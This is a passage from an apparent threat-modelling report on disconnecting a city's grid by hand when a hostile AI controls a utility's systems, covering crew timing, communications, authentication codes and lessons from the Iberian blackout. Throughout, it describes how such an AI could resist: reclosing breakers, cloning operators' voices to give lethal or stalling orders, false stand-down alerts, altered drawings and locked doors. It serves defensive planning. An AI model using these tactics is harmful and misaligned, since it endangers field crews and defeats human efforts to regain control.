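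| Crews have to return to 6 of the 30 sites, or 1 of the 6 | 4 h 5 min | 2 h 25 min |

For a large job, the number of sites per crew has the most effect on how long the work takes. Halving the number of crews adds two and a half hours to the 30-site job, which is a bigger increase than doubling any one of the times would cause. Halving the number of sites saves more time than switching twice as fast, so planners should first look for a boundary that crosses fewer lines.

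For six sites with six crews, slow mobilisation adds almost as much time as losing half the crews. Calling people in takes nearly half of the total, and adding crews won't shorten it. A utility could save most of the 45 minutes by sending crews to the tie-line substations as soon as it becomes suspicious, before anyone has decided to separate. If the crews are already waiting at the breakers, only the 20 minutes of work at each site remains, plus any pauses between lines. The formula also counts time only from when somebody gives the order, and the confusion before that could last longer than the drive, as it did in San Bruno.

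The night row assumes 90 minutes to mobilise, because most people are asleep at home, and 30 minutes of work at each site, because crews have to check switches by flashlight. Emptier roads might make up for some of the delay.

In the storm row, mobilising still takes 90 minutes and work at each site 30 minutes, as at night, but travel doubles to an hour per site. Only seven of the 10 crews, or four of the six, are available because the others are repairing fallen lines. The 30-site job then takes almost three times as long as in good conditions. The formula doesn't include time lost to lightning or high wind, which could stop outdoor switching for a while. An AI that wanted to keep control of a grid would have good reason to wait for a stormy night, so a utility should not plan around the good-weather figure.

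The last row applies only to hostile control. If an AI closes some breakers again after the crews leave, the crews have to make an extra round, which is manageable if it happens once. If a share q of the visited sites is switched back after every visit, N sites need an average of N/(1 − q) visits. When q is one half, 30 sites need 60 visits, and the job takes as long as it would with half the crews. As q approaches 1, the number of visits grows without limit.

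Leaving a crew at every site would prevent this, but 30 sites would need 30 crews. Securing each switch on the first visit takes far fewer crews. If padlocking the disconnect and cutting its motor supply take an extra 10 minutes, 10 crews can finish the 30-site job in 3 hours 45 minutes. That is half an hour longer than without these steps, but 20 minutes shorter than if crews skipped them and had to return to six sites once.

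## What field crews depend on

The estimate of an hour and a half for the example city assumes that six crews receive the order, believe it, get into the substations and know which switch to operate. An AI may be unable to stop a person from operating a switch by hand, but it could keep that person from learning which switch to operate, or when. This risk is greatest in the communications case, because the AI then controls the networks that carry the crews' instructions and reports.

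### Voice comes first

The North American Transmission Forum called running a grid without SCADA or EMS "Spare Tire" operation. The council in which utility chiefs and federal officials plan for national emergencies had asked how utilities would keep going if they lost their main and backup control systems together. In its 2017 paper responding to that question, the forum listed 11 capabilities operators would need. It surveyed a limited number of utilities to rank those capabilities.

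Voice links to other organisations ranked first, followed by voice links within the company. Area control error, a running measure of how far an area's generation is from what it should be, ranked third, and frequency readings ranked fourth. Monitoring and controlling the transmission system ranked fifth, and setting the output of power stations ranked sixth. Sending out staff as what the paper calls a "human remote terminal unit" ranked seventh. These staff replace the device that normally reports to SCADA by reading the meters, phoning in the numbers and operating switches on instruction. The last four were computer analysis of the grid's current state, schedules for exchanging power with neighbours, offline simulations, and forecasts of demand and wind.

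Field staff probably rank below telephones because a person at a substation can do little for the control room without a way to talk to it. At least half of the utilities that answered had more than two layers of backup for the top four capabilities. That is reassuring for storms and equipment failures, but less so for an intruder. A desk phone, a mobile phone and a radio mast may all depend on the same fibre, and an AI that controls it could affect all three.

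The eight utilities in the study by FERC and NERC expected to use voice communication far more than usual if they lost SCADA, and warned that losing voice as well would slow them further. All of them worried that a large emergency would overload the public mobile network. Those that relied on SCADA had their own radio or other wireless systems for reaching field staff, which they maintained themselves to avoid depending on outside companies. All eight had satellite phones or similar equipment for reaching neighbouring operators and important power stations, but only one had many for its field crews. Users complained of the delay on satellite calls and expected limited capacity when everyone needed it at once.

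| Channel | Weakness in an ordinary emergency | What an AI that held the networks could do | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and landline telephones | Lines or exchanges fail | Block calls, listen in, or answer in someone's place | Treating every call as unproven |
| Mobile phones | Congestion, and masts that lose power | The same | Priority service, though only against congestion |
| Company radio | Gaps in coverage | The same, if the masts connect through a captured network | Direct radio-to-radio mode over short distances |
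| Satellite phones | Delay, limited capacity, poor reception indoors | Probably little, unless it also held the satellite company's systems | A set for every crew, with the numbers already stored |
| A messenger in a car | Slow | Little | Agreed meeting places |

Some measures that help when operators lose their control system make the situation worse when a hostile AI is running it. FERC's study commends letting important substation devices switch to a mobile connection when the normal link fails, so that the control room keeps receiving readings. It also suggests that protection staff read some substation devices remotely during an emergency. A crew that unplugged only the main link would leave these backup connections open to the AI.

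Most of the eight utilities also used outside companies' systems to send mass alerts to staff by phone and computer. An AI with access to such a system could block the call-out or tell everyone that the emergency was over. In the good-weather estimate, getting crews on the road already takes almost half the time, so a false stand-down message at the start might be more effective than anything the AI did later at the substations.

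### How a switching order can kill

A switching order is an instruction to operate one named piece of equipment. Control-room staff usually write out the whole sequence of orders in advance, and a second person checks it. An operator then reads one step to the field worker, who writes it down and repeats it. The worker waits for the operator to confirm that the repetition is correct, then goes to the switch, compares its label with the order, operates it and reports the result. NERC's communication rules require this repetition and confirmation when one person gives another a spoken operating instruction.

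The routine is strict because a wrong instruction can kill. It could send current into a line that another crew is repairing, or lead a crew to connect protective grounds to a live line, causing a short circuit a few metres from them.

Reading an order back guards against mishearing but not against an impostor, who can simply confirm the repetition. An AI with a good copy of an operator's voice could follow the procedure perfectly while giving a lethal order. It might achieve more with a routine order, such as telling the sixth crew to wait for further instructions. The city would then stay connected, and nobody at the substation would see anything wrong.

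Criminals already use cloned voices. In mid-2025 an impostor left voice messages for senior officials, including foreign ministers, using an AI-generated imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. A conversation about a particular substation is harder to fake than a recorded message, but an AI that had spent months on a utility's telephone network could have learned how the operators talk, who is on shift and what they call each piece of equipment.

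### Proving who gave the order

People who receive a suspicious call often hang up and ring back on a number they know, which works against a caller with a false number. If the AI controls a communications network, it may also control the exchange that connects the second call, and could answer that one too. Asking the caller something only a colleague would know, such as a detail of last week's lunch, is not much safer if the AI has been reading the staff's messages.

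FERC's study advises utilities to make sure their backup voice channels are reliable and to practise using them. It does not cover how to prove who is speaking. A utility could verify speakers with code sheets printed on an offline computer and handed out in person. Each code should work only once, because the AI may record it and reuse it.

Each code should also be tied to one order. If a code only proves that the operator is on the line, an AI intercepting the call could let the operator read it out, then change "open line 3" to "open line 4" in the same voice. If the sheet has different code words for opening line 3 and opening line 4, the AI cannot turn one order into the other. It could still hold back a genuine code and deliver it at a worse moment, so each code must be valid only for a short period.

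Crews need codes for their own reports as well. Otherwise, a faked voice could convince the coordinator that all six lines are open while one crew is still looking for a key. Every additional check takes time and gives tired people another chance to make a mistake, so it makes sense to reserve the codes for orders to move a switch, orders to stand down and reports that a line is open.

Blocking a call is easier than forging one, and no code can prevent it. Crews therefore need a written instruction for what to do if they hear nothing. Telling all six to open their breakers at a fixed time would be dangerous, because the lines might still be carrying heavy flows and the last ones connected could overload. A safer instruction would have each crew open its breaker at a set time only if the meter beside them shows a flow within a set limit. If the flow is higher, someone drives to an agreed meeting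 place to ask what to do.

### Drawings and meter readings

All eight utilities in FERC's study mark up printed diagrams when they have no working screens. One has a paper map of its whole transmission system on the wall and uses coloured magnets to show which lines are in service. Some keep up-to-date instructions and diagrams at the substations they would need first in a blackout, and at one utility, field staff always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles.

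Printing a drawing protects it from later changes, but an AI could have altered it before anyone printed it. A diagram that shows a line ending at the wrong breaker would be enough to send a crew to the wrong cabinet. Older printouts are a useful check, although they may leave out equipment added since. The best check is to compare the drawing with every label at the substation and to do so again whenever the equipment changes, though people tend to put off the repeat checks.

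Substation meters generally show amperes, while control room operators work in megawatts. The FERC study describes operators who use printed tables to convert between the two. For a three-phase line, the normal kind, the power is about √3 × V × I, where V is the voltage and I the current, as long as voltage and current are nearly in step. A reading of 250 amperes on a 230-kilovolt line therefore means roughly 100 megawatts, the flow on each of the example city's lines. A plain ammeter does not show the direction of power flow, so a coordinator adding up imports and exports also needs a power meter or a reading from the relay.

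At some of the utilities, technicians planned to read detailed values from the digital relays. In the device case, they would have to measure the current with a portable instrument instead.

### Doors, vehicles and police lines

A card reader that checks each card against a central server will stop admitting people if the AI changes the list of authorized cards or blocks the connection. Some readers keep a local copy of the list, but the AI could have altered that too. Facebook's engineers were delayed getting into their own buildings in 2021, even though nobody was trying to keep them out. A crew can avoid this problem by carrying an ordinary key that opens the gate, the control building and the breaker cabinets. Storing the key in an electronic key safe would defeat the purpose, because the AI might be able to keep the safe locked.

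Some fleet-tracking systems can remotely prevent a truck's engine from starting, and many crews rely on a phone to find sites they seldom visit. A utility could keep a few trucks without remote immobilisers for its tie-line crews and put a road map in each. Some utilities fit their trucks with generators and communications equipment so that crews can work when both the grid and the public networks are down, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017).

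The same study found that police and investigators could also delay crews. Utilities and police often had only informal, high-level agreements about access to damaged sites, and an officer at a roadblock might never have heard of them. After a cyberattack, investigators might treat the affected systems as evidence and forbid a crew that had reached the substation to touch the equipment. The National Academies recommended formal credentials for selected utility staff. An AI that could forge messages from officials could easily exploit an informal arrangement, but local police who already recognise a physical badge can let a crew through without making a telephone call.

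### Batteries, fuel and food

Substation batteries at all eight utilities in FERC's study were typically designed to last at least eight hours. The grid normally keeps charging them during a planned separation, so the eight hours begin only if the station loses power, either because officials accept a blackout or because the new island collapses. Staff can make the batteries last longer by switching off equipment they do not need. Crews should finish any electrical switching while the batteries still have charge.

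Some of the utilities had permanent generators with their own fuel at every substation on their planned restoration routes. Others had portable generators and chargers they could bring in. An AI in the communications case could not drain a battery in a station it could no longer reach, but it could cancel a fuel delivery or send the truck elsewhere.

Diesel deteriorates in storage, so some utilities bought long-life fuel or checked their stocks regularly. Several had contracts for priority fuel deliveries in an emergency. One pointed out that the pumps that fill the delivery trucks need electricity, and the doors of the trucks' garages may need it too, so a power cut could prevent deliveries despite these contracts.

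Substations are also uncomfortable for a 12-hour stay. The control buildings generally had heating or cooling and often a cot or two, but few outside the cities had water or a toilet. None of the utilities could count on food there, though crews on call often keep some in their vehicles. The utilities planned to send meals and book hotel rooms, as they do after storms, but a hotel in the blacked-out area may have no power. They normally make these arrangements through websites, payment cards and telephones. Cash, a few days' food at each tie-line substation and a relief crew with a fixed arrival time would make them less dependent on those systems.

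### Telephones and remote control in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm Spanish time, after a chain of generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack, so this was a very large case of lost control.

Restoring the transmission grid took more than eight hours in both countries. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reported that Portugal finished at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain at around 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours. Many substations received power much earlier, so their batteries did not have to last that long, but batteries at the last substations to receive power did.

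According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely when they tried to reconnect customers. Power had already returned to these substations and the companies had permission to add customers, but they had to send staff by road. Control centres also had difficulty communicating with these crews, and in at least one case the national grid operator's control centre had difficulty communicating with the distributors' control centres. The companies eventually solved these problems, but both contributed to the delay.

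The two failures are more serious together because a company that loses remote control needs its telephones most, and the same loss of power is weakening them. An AI could benefit from this without attacking the telephone network. It could cause a blackout and wait for the batteries at the masts to run down, if it could keep its own computers running.

Data centers did better than the connections between them. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures spread to the internet, reports that eight operators kept their Iberian data centers running. Unless local power returned within 12 hours, some of them must have had more fuel than the 12-hour minimum in a widely used industry standard. *SPARC* also reports that traffic fell by 33% to 70% at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to each other. Part of that drop was presumably because homes and offices had no power to go online.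 Even if a utility runs its emergency telephone system from a well-protected data center, its crews could still be unable to reach it.

Klaus Kaschnitz, who coordinated the European investigation, wants telecommunications to last at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That is three times as long as substation batteries are usually designed to run, according to FERC's study. The Spanish government's report proposes requiring critical operators to have backup communications such as satellite phones.

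Longer-lasting backup power for mobile networks is expensive because they have so many masts. Spain has drafted a rule that would require it. CNMC (2026), the country's competition and markets regulator, supported stronger protection but wanted the requirement phased in. A week later, in its report on the blackout, CNMC urged the government to complete the rule. Until such rules take effect, a utility has to assume that public mobile phones may stop working before its crews have finished.

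### Skills that people rarely use

Automation can weaken the skills people need when it fails. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber et al., 2016), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, examined this at Green Mountain Power, a utility in Vermont. Vermont had just equipped about 95% of its substations with SCADA. In the study, operators worked through simulated outages with automated switches that can isolate a fault and reroute power on their own.

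Burnham and colleagues were concerned that an operator who expects the machine to act may stop following the state of the grid, and then react slowly when something is wrong. They call this being "out-of-the-loop" and give the 2003 blackout as an example. They describe their findings, which come from one company's distribution network, as preliminary. The study looked at people in control rooms, so we can only infer that a field worker who has not opened a particular breaker by hand for ten years probably has a similar problem.

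The Iberian restoration is firmer evidence that rarely used abilities may fail when people need them. According to the Spanish government, several power stations required to start without outside electricity could not do so steadily. In Portugal, two such stations succeeded only after failed attempts, the second almost five hours into the blackout. These failures involved plants rather than switching crews, but the plants had been reliable on paper.

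Hand isolation is easier to rehearse than a full grid restart because a utility can practise on one line at a time. When it tests a tie-line breaker during maintenance, it can give the order over the backup radio and check that the crew has the right key, drawing and code sheet, without opening all six lines at once. Restarting a whole grid is almost impossible to practise because, as the National Academies point out, somebody would have to shut it down first.

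By 2016, a few of the utilities in FERC's study had begun to hold restoration exercises without SCADA. They found that teamwork mattered a great deal, and that using the paper forms for meter readings showed them how to improve the forms. One made videos of particular substations for staff who do not normally work there. Another found that it had to teach its distribution crews to take orders from the transmission operators in a grid restart, because after a storm they take them from the distribution control center. An AI could easily mislead a crew that is unsure which control room is in charge.

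The US military's research agency, DARPA, has come closest to rehearsing hostile control. Its RADICS programme held exercises on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, in which utility engineers and security researchers had to restart a small, isolated grid while mock attackers interfered. This models an AI incident better than a drill in which the computers simply stop responding. However, the grid was small, the attackers were human, and the participants knew an attack was under way. GridEx, the exercise that NERC holds every two years, covers far more companies, and the most recent took place in November 2025. Its participants respond to a simulated attack without operating the live grid, so it tests communication better than it tests whether hand-operated equipment works.

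### What remote switching is worth

Remote switching is still the better choice for everyday operation, because switching by hand takes far more labor. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations in its restoration after the Iberian blackout. If crews had done them all by hand, at only five minutes each, the work would have taken about 580 hours, excluding travel to substations. That is equivalent to nearly 40 crews switching without a break for 15 and a half hours. The real number would be much higher, because many operations have to happen in a set order at places far apart.

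Remote operation also prevents some emergencies. Spain controls its voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when operators connect them. At 12:32 on the day of the blackout, about 58% of the available capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they did it manually, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). "Manually" most likely means that someone in a control room decided on each operation and sent the command. A crew that had to drive to the reactors would have taken even longer.

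Remote switching is also safer, because an operator at a desk is far from the arc if a breaker fails and does not have to drive through a storm to reach it. Every hand-switching drill puts people back beside high-voltage equipment, where a mistake could injure someone or cause an outage. A utility that drills constantly for a rare attack might do more harm than good.

The amount of work depends mostly on how many sites a utility wants to be able to switch by hand. If a crew of two spends four hours at each site twice a year, the example city's six tie-line substations take 96 hours of work a year. Lithuania's 240 substations would take 3,840 hours, roughly two full-time jobs, and the utility would also have to maintain hand controls, paper drawings and backup radios at every one. Keeping the tie-line substations ready takes little work by comparison, and they are the sites where a late or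 misled crew would leave the whole city connected.
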